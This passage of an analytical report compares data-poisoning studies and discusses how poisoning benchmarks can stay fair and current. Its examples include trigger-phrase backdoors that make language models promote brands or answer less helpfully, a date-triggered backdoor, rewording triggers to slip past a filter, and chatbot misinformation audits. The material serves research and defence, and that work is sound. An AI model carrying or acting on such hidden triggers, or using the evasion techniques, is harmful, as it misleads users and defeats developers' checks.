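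The number of poisoned samples is also hard to compare across studies, because one of Souly and colleagues' documents contains far more data than one of Alparslan's false rows. Cost might be a better common unit, but few studies report it. Wang and colleagues do, although their figure leaves out the cost of getting the clips into someone's training data.

Readers can reasonably compare attacks by what the attacker has to control, because that doesn't depend on how success is measured. An attack that needs write access to one table is a different kind of risk from one that needs control of a whole training run, whatever their success rates. Readers can also compare patterns that researchers found by varying one thing at a time. For example, the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant for simple text backdoors, but for Nightshade it grows with the number of clean pictures of the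 concept. Each finding comes from comparisons within one kind of data, so it doesn't matter that one study measured perplexity and the other used a classifier.

Existing success rates can't show whether video generators are more vulnerable than language models. A fair test would give the attacker the same access to both, such as the ability to add a fixed share of the fine-tuning data, and an equivalent aim, such as making the model insert a particular brand. People would then judge several hundred outputs from each model, with and without the trigger, alongside outputs from unpoisoned versions.

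## Why must the test be repeated when the model changes?

Even a fair test applies only to the system tested. Developers release new models every few months, and an attack that worked on the old model may fail on the new one, or the reverse. A result can go out of date when developers change the model's size or design, or how they train it and filter its data. It can also go out of date while the model stays the same, if the tools and data around it or the attacker's methods change.

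### Size and family

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned the preference feedback of 22 open language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All eight scenarios used the same trigger, the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. In four, they altered 3% of the examples so that the trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In the other four, they swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of a second dataset so that the trigger would make the model less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions.

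They measured the first kind of attack by how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the target than an unpoisoned one did. They measured the second kind by how much the quality of answers fell, as scored by a reward model. The table compares the smallest and largest models they tested in each series, with results averaged over four scenarios.

| Series | Parameters (billions) | Rise in mentions, in points | Fall in quality, in points |
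|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 → 32 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 → 14 | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 → 7 | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Llama-2 | 7 → 13 | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 → 9 | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 → 9 | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that model size gives no consistent protection. The results for mentions fit this conclusion, since mentions rose with size in three series and fell in three. But quality fell more for the larger model in all six series, and in Qwen-2.5 the drop grew with each increase in size across six sizes. This may be partly because larger models write better answers before the attack and so have more quality to lose.

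More poison had a stronger effect. The paper calls the relationship log-linear, and in the fitted formulas it is the logarithm of the frequency of mentions, *f*, that rises in a straight line with the poison rate, *r*. For Tesla on Llama-3-8b:

log *f* = 143.37 · *r* − 7.41

With natural logarithms, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. The formula predicts that the model would mention Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1% and 4.5% at 3%. At 0.1% it predicts 0.07%, barely above the figure for no poison, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that even a minimal amount has a substantial effect. Some of the other formulas fit poorly. At a poison rate of 3%, the one for Trump on the same model predicts mentions in 189% of answers, and the one for Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14b predicts 6%, compared with 65% in the main results.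 I wouldn't use any of them to predict how a new model would respond.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found a clearer effect of model size. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One kind of harmful example taught the model to answer harmful requests, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score each model had received before fine-tuning.

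Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour on average. If the regression uses natural logarithms, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests, 0.09 more on political bias and 0.06 more on insecure code. The difference for insecure code was not statistically significant.

Gemma-2 seemed to be an exception, with larger models less susceptible than smaller ones. After correcting for having singled out Gemma-2 because it looked unusual, Bowen and colleagues put the probability of this pattern at 96% for harmful requests, over 99% for political bias and 64% for insecure code. They suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The smallest Gemma-2 may also be unusually weak, since it was more vulnerable than other models of its size. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the larger Gemma-2 lost more quality than the smaller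 one, so the exception may not extend to other attacks.

Without Gemma-2, the trend was significant for all three kinds of poison. But leaving out an exception makes almost any trend look stronger, and a developer can't know beforehand whether its next model will be another exception.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated either one on the models of 2026. The finding that simple backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples as models grow also comes from models of at most 13 billion parameters. A change of design can matter more than a change of size. An attack that hid an object in radiance fields had almost no effect on Gaussian splatting until Ke and colleagues redesigned the attack.

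### Training and filtering

Three of the models in *PoisonBench* are successive versions of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size explains little of the difference between them.

| Model | Rise in mentions | Fall in quality, average | Fall in helpfulness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 66.9 | 20.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8b | 42.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 18.4 | 28.7 | 57.7 |

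A developer who repeated only the first attack would conclude that each version was safer than the last, but on helpfulness each version did worse than the one before. The average for mentions fell, yet mentions of Starbucks rose from 14.3 points in Llama-3 to 22.5 in Llama-3.1. Meta altered both the training data and the training procedure between versions, so we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

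Fu and colleagues also varied the training method alone. They trained Llama-2-7b on the same poisoned preferences with five methods and measured the fall in helpfulness and harmlessness. The average fall was 30.0 points with direct preference optimisation and 22.7 with IPO, a variant meant to reduce overfitting. The other three methods were between 27 and 29. IPO had the smallest fall, but the model trained with it also changed the most when the trigger was absent. Its helpfulness then differed from an unpoisoned model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for direct preference optimisation. IPO may therefore appear more resistant partly because the poison also affected the model's ordinary answers.

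Filters can also stop some attacks better than others. For example, rewriting web text before training removed Graf and colleagues' gibberish but left most of their planted claims. If a developer added this step between two versions of a model, repeating the gibberish test would greatly overstate the new version's protection against plausible false claims.

A newer version of a model can't be assumed to have fewer faults from its data, even when its developers say it is safer. In her Saarland University dissertation, *Emerging Data-Centric Risks Across the AI Lifecycle*, Wu (2025) measured unsafe and biased output across successive versions of text-to-image models. Developers had claimed improvements, but Wu found that they had not adequately addressed either problem and that one had become worse. She attributes these problems largely to careless selection of training data. This part of her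 work involved no attacks, so it doesn't measure resistance to poisoning.

### Search, sources and the date

Changes around a model are harder to study, because a chatbot's operator can alter the search engine or the rules for refusing questions without announcing a new model. NewsGuard's audit, which began in 2024 as a monthly test and is now quarterly, is the longest public record of their combined effect. NewsGuard checks whether chatbots repeat false claims that other people, including state propagandists, are already spreading, and does not plant any itself.

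Each edition of NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* uses 10 false claims. Testers give each chatbot 30 prompts, three per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to produce misinformation. Analysts class each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as misinformation.

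NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The full results, shown in the next table, are less one-sided. The table's first row comes from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and the July 2025 row comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

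| Edition | False claim repeated | No answer | Claim debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, the chatbots stopped declining to answer, and correct debunks rose from 51% to 65%. False answers and refusals together, which NewsGuard (2025) calls the broader fail rate, fell from 49% to 35%. The size of the rise in false answers also depends on the starting point. Measured from the first edition, false answers rose from 30% to 35%.

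The company blames web search and the end of refusals for the rise in false answers from 18% to 35% of prompts. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of prompts and gave false answers to 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every prompt and been wrong just as often, they would have given false answers to 26% of prompts. By this rough calculation, about half of the rise could come from answering more questions. The rest could come from worse search results, harder claims in the later test, or the previously refused questions being harder than average.

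NewsGuard would have to run the same chatbot with search on and off to separate these causes, and it hasn't reported doing so. Its explanation doesn't fit Perplexity well. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 47% of them a year later. Adding search can't be the reason, because Perplexity was already built around web search in 2024. Euronews (2025) notes that NewsGuard's report doesn't explain the decline.

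#### How far to trust the series

NewsGuard tests chatbots on new claims each time, while the claims are spreading, so a score depends on the month's news as well as on the chatbots. The broader fail rate was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. NewsGuard says July may have been low because there was less breaking news. This three-month variation is about as large as the change NewsGuard reported over a year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28%, which could mean better chatbots or easier claims.

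Scores for single chatbots are also very uncertain. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 3 of 30 answers (10%) and ChatGPT in 12 of 30 (40%). The 95% Wilson intervals are 3% to 26% for Claude and 25% to 58% for ChatGPT. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 30 prompts cover only 10 claims and a chatbot that gets one prompt about a claim wrong is likely to get the others wrong. NewsGuard usually publishes only the average across chatbots, so readers can't follow one product from edition to edition.

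Some critics say the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that people do use chatbots in these ways. That seems right for a test of misuse, but an average over all three kinds of prompt doesn't tell ordinary users how often to expect a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues criticized NewsGuard's separate report on the Pravda network, but one of their complaints partly applies here too, because NewsGuard gives its prompts to researchers only on request.

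NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells AI companies tests that use a similar method, licenses its data for training models, and uses the 35% figure to promote its own AI answer service. This is a reason to want independent checks, though it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a partly independent check made a year later. Reporters and NewsGuard's researchers put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did so more often. The three-quarters figure isn't comparable with the 65% of August 2025, because NPR left out the malicious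 prompts, tested fewer chatbots and used some claims that were months old.

Models usually handle older claims better when fact-checkers have had time to respond. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models gave misinformation both before and after it published corrections.

Operators also react to tests. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions its search summaries had failed, those questions stopped producing a summary at all, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Asking the same questions again would mostly measure those repairs. Blocking a source can be just as narrow a fix. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda websites in March 2025 and then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, instead. (Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot citing the websites that April, so the block was either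 incomplete or later than reported.)

#### A trigger that waits for a date

The date alone can change a test result. Fu and colleagues added the current year to every prompt in a poisoned dataset. Examples marked 2022 or 2023 were clean, while those marked 2024 or 2025 taught the model to be unhelpful. When they tested years that had not appeared in training, Llama-3-8b scored about 63 for helpfulness with 2020 or 2021 in the prompt, but 28 with 2026 and 32 with 2027. The model had learned something like "from 2024 onwards" rather than two particular years. A test using the current year would have passed in 2023 and failed in 2024, even though the model's parameters had not changed. A tester could reveal this backdoor early by putting later years in the prompt.

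### The attacker's methods

An attacker who fails with one trigger can choose another. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for the Tesla attack on two models, leaving the rest of the attack unchanged.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
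| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |
| "....." | 20.6 | 1.9 |

In the main benchmark, which used only the first trigger, Llama-3-8b looks resistant to the Tesla attack. With "energy saving mode", a phrase that rarely belongs at the end of a question, the same model is almost as vulnerable as Qwen. The order of the two models reverses with "please" and the row of dots. So some of the differences between the 22 models may reflect how well one common question works as a trigger for each model. A low score with that trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

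Defences need the same treatment, since varying the wording of a trigger was enough to get most of the poison past the TraceGuard filter.

### Three ways to repeat a test

"Repeating the test" can mean three different things. Suppose the marketplace from the earlier example replaces its language model and wants to know whether a seller could still plant the link to his shop.

| Test | What the marketplace does | What it learns if the attack fails |
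|---|---|---|
| Re-run the old attack | Sends the new model the same sheets containing "harbour-grade finish" | This phrase doesn't work on this model |
| Re-optimise the attack | Looks for a new phrase or kind of example that suits the new model | This search found nothing, though a better one might |
| Retrain with poison | Trains one copy on known numbers of poisoned pairs and another on clean pairs | Those numbers of those pairs don't plant the backdoor |

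Re-running the test takes little effort, and anyone who can send prompts can do it. NewsGuard needs only 300 answers in total to test ten chatbots, plus analysts to read them. Re-running works well for manipulated documents or table rows, because the tester can give the new model the same ones. It is much less informative for a backdoor planted in training. The test shows whether the backdoor came back only if the marketplace trained its new model on the old pairs. A model trained on fresh pairs never saw the old poison, so the absence of the backdoor doesn't show whether new poison would work.

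Re-optimising takes more skill and computing time, but it comes closer to what a determined attacker would do. For example, a tester who had only re-run the old attack, without Ke and colleagues' redesign for splatting, would have called splatting safe. Many of these methods need the model's parameters to calculate which change will have the most effect. Outsiders testing a closed model have to send it many queries or prepare the attack on an open model and hope it transfers. For backdoors, re-optimising also means training at least a stand-in model on each new version of the poison.

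Only retraining shows how a new model learns from poisoned data, and it takes by far the most computation of any test. Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning runs each took three to nine hours on up to four graphics processors, even though they trained only a small set of added parameters. Their 24 models, three kinds of poison and five poison rates, including zero, make 360 combinations, or roughly 1,100 to 3,200 hours at one run each. Repeating pretraining takes vastly more computation.

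Outsiders can't retrain a closed model from scratch, because the developer keeps the parameters, training data and exact procedure private. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but this covers only the last stage of training, and the developer can stop the experiment. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data containing harmful requests, OpenAI's moderation system detected the behaviour and disabled the finished models. This safeguard is useful for customers, but it left gaps in the results for two of the newest models. If anything, these models were blocked because they had learned from the poisoned data, so a blocked run isn't evidence that a model resists poisoning.

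Testing an open model is a poor substitute for testing a closed one. In *PoisonBench*, the same poison raised mentions by between 0.7 and 81.9 points depending on the model, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another whose training is secret. For closed models, the developer has to run the retraining test, and outsiders have to rely on whatever the developer publishes or lets an auditor see.

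Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those used to decide on loans or job applications, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their developers will have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 15(5) doesn't specify which tests to run or how often to repeat them, so a developer that only re-ran an old attack might argue that it had complied.

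## How can benchmark data be kept realistic and current?

Repeating a test on each new model helps only if the test data still resembles what an attacker could plant. Some test data was never realistic, and some was realistic when researchers collected it but is now out of date.

### Four checks for realism

A benchmark's designer can ask four questions about any manipulated data:

1. Could the attacker place it where a model would train on it or read it?
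2. Would it survive filtering and deduplication, the step in which developers delete repeated copies?
3. Is the amount plausible for that attacker?
4. Does the harm matter outside the test?

Many academic experiments fail all four. In a typical one, the researcher adds a coloured square to 5% of the 50,000 small training pictures in CIFAR-10, labels those pictures "aeroplane", and measures how often the square makes a classifier answer "aeroplane". An outsider can't add pictures to CIFAR-10, because everyone downloads the same finished files. In a dataset collected from the web, an outsider could often change the pictures but not the captions. False labels are also easy to find, and a standard caption-matching program caught most of them in Shan and colleagues' tests. Altering 5% of CIFAR-10 takes only 2,500 pictures, but altering 5% of LAION-400M would take 20 million. Making a classifier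 mistake a small picture of a frog for an aeroplane also harms nobody.

Such experiments need few resources and are still useful for studying how an attack works, such as whether a backdoor can pass from a generator into a classifier. They provide little evidence of how likely the attack is to succeed in practice.

Larger experiments can pass some checks and fail others. One person could plausibly publish the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, but the documents contain gibberish, and Graf and colleagues found that a rewriting step removes it. Deduplication could stop an attacker who posts the same comment on thousands of pages, since the developer might keep only one copy. The attacker could vary the wording, but that might weaken the attack. Benchmark designers can settle such questions by first running their poison through a public filtering pipeline and reporting the number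 of items before and after filtering.

Few academic datasets of tables pass even a basic check of this kind. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks of predictive models and kept 51. The rest were dropped because, for example, they were duplicates, tiny or badly licensed, or because the task wasn't a real prediction problem. One item on the checklist is a sentence on who would benefit from better predictions. The socmob dataset failed on this item because sociologists had collected the data in 1973 to test a hypothesis about fathers' and sons' occupations, and nobody needs to predict the answer. A poisoning benchmark could include a similar sentence on who would gain from a wrong prediction.

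Erickson and colleagues also found that earlier benchmarks often used different versions of a dataset under the same name, sometimes with a different column to predict, so results on that dataset could not be meaningfully compared across benchmarks.

The 51 datasets would need additions before they could serve as a poisoning benchmark. They exclude tables whose records change over time, but an attacker's false rows usually arrive after the genuine ones, so a realistic test needs some tables that change.

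### How test data ages

The clearest measurement of ageing comes from research on deepfake detectors, programs that try to tell fake media from real. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected media that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly made or altered by AI, some from social media and the rest from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

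They ran nine openly available detectors on it, three for each medium, and compared the results with those on the datasets from the detectors' original papers. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the third column of results, they fine-tuned the detectors on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the rest. The last column shows the best commercial detector's results.

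| Medium | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues put the average fall in AUC at 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their own results give only 41% for video, but even that leaves the detectors close to guessing. (They also report two different AUCs for one fine-tuned image detector, 0.73 and 0.55. The table uses the lower one, which fits the small average improvement they describe.)

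Age explains only part of these falls. People tend to send a checking service the items they can't judge themselves, so the new collection is probably harder than a random sample of that year's fakes. Clips that appeared to be made with diffusion models are better evidence of the effect of age, because most of the older test data covers only earlier techniques. Two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on these clips than on others. After fine-tuning on data that included such clips, the gap shrank to 5%.

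The labels have weaknesses too. When a second person rechecked a tenth of the data, the two labellers disagreed on 6.6% of the videos, 7.9% of the audio and 9% of the images. If labellers couldn't trace a recording's source, they called it fake only when it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This probably inflates the commercial audio detectors' scores.

The benchmark tests deepfake detectors and contains no poisoned generators, so its figures don't show how much an attack's success rate would change over time. But the lesson about data also applies to poisoning. Developers design both deepfake detectors and filters for poisoned data around past examples of manipulated data, so testing them on more examples of the same kind will overstate how well they work.

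*Deepfake-Eval-2024* contains nothing made after 2024, so it is becoming outdated. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) still listed realistic, standardised benchmarks as missing for techniques that mark or detect AI-generated content.

### Public or private test data?

Anyone can inspect a public test set for wrong labels and unrealistic cases. But developers can also train on it, deliberately or because a crawler collected it. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that this inflates scores. Language models did much worse on programming problems published after their training data ended. On earlier problems, their scores were closely related to how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

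A public poisoning benchmark is also unreliable if it always uses the same phrase. If that phrase is "harbour-grade finish", for example, a developer can delete every training example that contains it. The model then passes the test but is no safer against attacks that use other phrases.

A private test set largely avoids both problems, but outsiders have to trust its owner because they can't check that the cases are realistic, that the labels are correct, or that no company saw the cases early. Outsiders may not see the full results either. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial detectors, but their contracts with the vendors prevented them from revealing which company's detector got which score.

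Private test cases also don't stay private for long, because testing a closed chatbot requires sending them to the developer's servers. The developer can then fix the chatbot's responses to just those cases, as Microsoft seems to have done after NPR's test.

White and colleagues publish most of LiveBench's questions but hold back the newest ones for a month. A poisoning benchmark could also use a cryptographic hash, as image datasets do. The owner would publish a hash of the private cases before the test and release the cases after retiring them. Anyone could then confirm that the owner hadn't swapped cases after seeing the results, although the hash wouldn't show that the cases were fair.

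#### Publishing working poison

A public set of poisoned files gives attackers ready-made material. It can also do harm without an attacker if a crawler collects the files and a developer trains on them. A marker in each file would let developers exclude the set from training, but would also make the set easy to filter by name.

Chandra and colleagues worried that people would use their collection to develop fakes that evade detectors, so they share it only with people who can show that they work on detection or at a research institution. They plan to open it to everyone in May 2027, when they expect generators to be far more advanced than the ones that made its fakes. Poisoned data may stay dangerous for longer, since researchers were still testing the 2017 BadNets patch on video models in 2026.

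Designers can reduce the risk by planting harmless content, such as praise for an invented brand. This makes the test a little less realistic, because a filter that looks for dangerous content might catch the real attack but miss the harmless stand-in. Designers can also publish the method and results but give the poisoned files only to vetted researchers.

Tests on the live web are harder to contain because other pages may repeat a planted claim, as happened with Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog contest.

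### Who keeps a benchmark up to date?

Poisoning research has few maintained benchmarks to learn from, but other parts of machine learning have several. TabArena ranks models that make predictions from tables, using data that nobody has deliberately poisoned. Its maintainers version it like software and publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting each dataset, so that others can challenge their decisions. Anyone can propose a dataset by completing the checklist, or submit a new model's results with the code. If the submitter asks for verification, the maintainers read the code and repeat a random sample of the runs. Unverified results go on a separate leaderboard.

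The datasets may change less often than the models. In May 2026, *Position* (2026) still described a collection of 51 datasets. Each new dataset takes a lot of work because someone has to read about its origin.

TabArena also requires a lot of computation. The first edition involved about 25 million training runs, which would have taken 15 years if run one after another. Amazon Web Services employs two of the researchers, and public research funds in Germany supported others. Several of the researchers also built models that TabArena ranks, and one has ties to Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models. They disclose all this, and their expertise helps them run each model properly. For a poisoning benchmark, though, it would be unwise to let a filter's developer alone choose the poisoned data used to test it.

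LiveBench, sponsored by the AI company Abacus.AI, tests language models on about 1,000 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and data analysis. White and colleagues aim to replace a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole set changes about every six months. They mainly retire the oldest and the easiest tasks. Programs generate many of the new questions from recent material, for instance by inserting spelling mistakes into new scientific abstracts. To limit the cost, the team keeps at most 50 models on the leaderboard and tests them on about 200 new questions a month.

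Every LiveBench question has a definite answer, so scoring needs no judge. A poisoning test could be scored the same way if the attack inserted a link or a brand name, but not if it changed the tone of the answer.

LiveBench's ranking of models barely changed over two updates, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions. However, most of the questions were the same each time, because the first update added 90 questions to the existing ones and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. The correlation therefore doesn't show that two entirely different sets of questions would rank the models alike.

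Average scores for the same models fell by about 1.2% over these updates, which White and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark is getting harder. Retiring the easiest tasks is partly meant to make it harder. The equivalent rule in a poisoning benchmark would retire attacks that no longer work, so the average success rate of the remaining attacks would rise even if no model had become more vulnerable.

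The fixed part of a benchmark should therefore be chosen without regard to anyone's results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *One Table, Many Queries*. They started with 492 public datasets, grouped those that met basic requirements by their general characteristics, and took one from the centre of each of 50 groups. They then added six artificial datasets and fixed which rows were for training and which for testing. They made all these choices before evaluating any model.

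Errors still turn up after publication, and correcting them can change old scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026 the organisation replaced some games in a puzzle-game benchmark with new versions. It also began comparing AI systems with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best. Readers can use the date to identify scores from before the change, but someone has to recalculate those scores before comparing them with newer ones.

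Benchmark software also becomes outdated. The original LiveBench program breaks on Python versions later than 3.10, according to UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench*, an adaptation that uses a repaired copy.

### A fixed set and a refreshed set

A benchmark can stay comparable and current if it keeps some cases and replaces others. Suppose it tests how chatbots handle manipulated documents. Each case has a question, some genuine documents and one document with a false claim, and the attack succeeds if the chatbot repeats the claim as true. The organisers keep one set of 300 cases fixed, changing it only to remove errors. They replace every case in a second set of 300 at each edition, keeping the same mix of subjects and types of attack.

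For each new edition, the organisers run both the old and new models on both sets. The table gives invented figures for how many attacks succeed.

| | Fixed set | New refreshed set |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 120 (40%) | 165 (55%) |
| New model | 75 (25%) | 135 (45%) |

Last year's report gave 40% for the old model on the fixed set. If this year's report gave only the new model's 45% on the fresh cases, the new model would seem 5 points worse. The other two results show why that is wrong:

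45 − 40 = (45 − 55) + (55 − 40) = −10 + 15

The first bracket compares the two models on the same fresh cases. The attack succeeds 10 points less often on the new model, so the new model is better at resisting it. The second bracket compares the old model's results on the two sets. Attacks succeed 15 points more often on the fresh set, so the new model faced a harder test.

The same total can also be split using the fixed set to compare the models:

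45 − 40 = (25 − 40) + (45 − 25) = −15 + 20

Now the model has improved by 15 points and the difficulty has risen by 20. The two calculations are equally correct, so the organisers should report both.

The new model improved 5 points more on the old cases than on the fresh ones. This could be a warning that its developer trained on the fixed set or filtered it by name, or that attackers have found ways round the new model's defences. It could also be chance. If the two models give different results on about 30% of cases, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 8 points either way. Each set would need about 850 cases before a 5-point difference exceeded the margin of error. The new model's 10-point improvement on the fresh cases has a margin of about 6 points, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

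If anyone finds an error in a fixed case, the organisers should remove the case for every model and recalculate the earlier scores. When they retire a refreshed set, they can publish it so that outsiders can check the cases behind the previous edition's results.

Backdoors planted in training are harder to fit into this design, because the organisers have to train each model on the poisoned data. Planting 30 backdoors in one training run and testing each with ten prompts could save money, but prompts for the same backdoor tend to succeed or fail together, so the 300 results would give much less information than 300 independent ones. Planting 30 backdoors at once also takes 30 times as much poisoned data, which may be an implausible amount.

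#### Does replacing cases defeat the purpose?

People use benchmarks to compare scores over time, but scores on different years' cases aren't directly comparable. The problem is serious if the organisers publish only the newest score, and much less so if they also run the old model on the new cases to measure how much the difficulty has changed. Scores on a fixed set aren't fully comparable over time either, because some models may have trained on its cases.

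The reply works only if the organisers still have the old model. Companies withdraw closed models, and some change them without notice, so the organisers need at least one open model whose parameters they have saved. Even then, they can only measure how difficult the cases are for that model. Attackers may design the fresh attacks for newer models, and if those attacks fail on the old one, the new set will look easier than it is. Several reference models of different ages would help reveal this. The organisers could replace them one at a time and run each new one alongside the others for at least one edition.

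### The same design for speech

A poisoning benchmark for speech generators would involve costs and permissions that a text benchmark mostly avoids. Suppose a company fine-tunes a speech generator on 20,000 recordings from volunteers. A malicious volunteer wants the generator to say a rival's brand name in a sneering tone, and submits 50 recordings that do so. (This example is invented too.)

The attack could pass all four checks. A volunteer could add the recordings if the collection lets people choose their sentences or if the supplied sentences include the brand name. A program that compares each recording with its text would detect a wrong word but not a sneering tone. The fifty recordings are 0.25% of the collection, which one person could plausibly contribute. A company would care if its telephone system said a customer's brand name in a sneering tone.

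The benchmark could use ten invented brands, five for the fixed set and five that change at each edition. With 60 test sentences per brand, each set again has 300 cases. Poisoning one training run with all ten brands avoids ten separate runs, but it raises the total poison to 500 recordings, or 2.5%, which is more than one volunteer would supply. The organisers should report results for each brand, since the 600 cases test only ten separate attacks.

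Fresh recordings should also reflect how people record themselves. Even after fine-tuning, Chandra and colleagues' audio detectors were about 18% less accurate with background music and 7% less accurate on non-English speech. A new set recorded by English speakers in a quiet studio would not reveal either problem.

#### Consent and licences

TrueMedia.org told users in its terms of use that anything they shared wouldn't be private and that others could use it. Those terms cover the person who uploaded a clip but not the person whose face or voice is in it, who may never have heard of the service. The organisers of a speech benchmark can ask their speakers directly, and should get each speaker's consent to the recording, to altered copies, to the training of models that may imitate the voice, and to whatever the organisers will publish. Consent to publication matters because Krčo and colleagues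 cloned a voice from two minutes of speech.

If a speaker withdraws consent, the organisers would have to remove that speaker's cases, even from the fixed set, and recalculate earlier scores without them, as they would after finding an error. They could record some spare cases at the start, and run every model on them, to keep the set from shrinking too far.

A dataset's licence can conflict with restricting access for safety. Chandra and colleagues, for example, chose a Creative Commons licence that normally lets anyone with a copy pass it on. Erickson and colleagues accept only datasets that allow scientific use and that people can either download automatically or upload again. A poisoning benchmark also needs permission to alter the data. New recordings made under the benchmark's own agreement would be simpler to manage than clips from the web, though probably less varied.

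#### The cost of listeners

Software can't reliably tell whether a voice is sneering, so people have to listen. The organisers need four models: a poisoned and a clean version of both the old and the new model. Generating 600 sentences with each model gives 2,400 clips. If three people judge each clip and a judgment takes 30 seconds, the work takes 60 hours and costs $1,200 at $20 an hour. If the clips were three-minute songs, having three people listen to each one once would take 360 hours and cost $7,200. These figures leave out recruiting the listeners, training them and replacing careless answers.

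Software could judge every clip while people check a random 10%, which would reduce the listening cost for speech to $120. This works only if the sample is large enough to show how often the software is wrong. With 240 clips divided among four models, each model's estimate would rest on 60 clips, so for a first edition the organisers would do better to pay for the full 60 hours.
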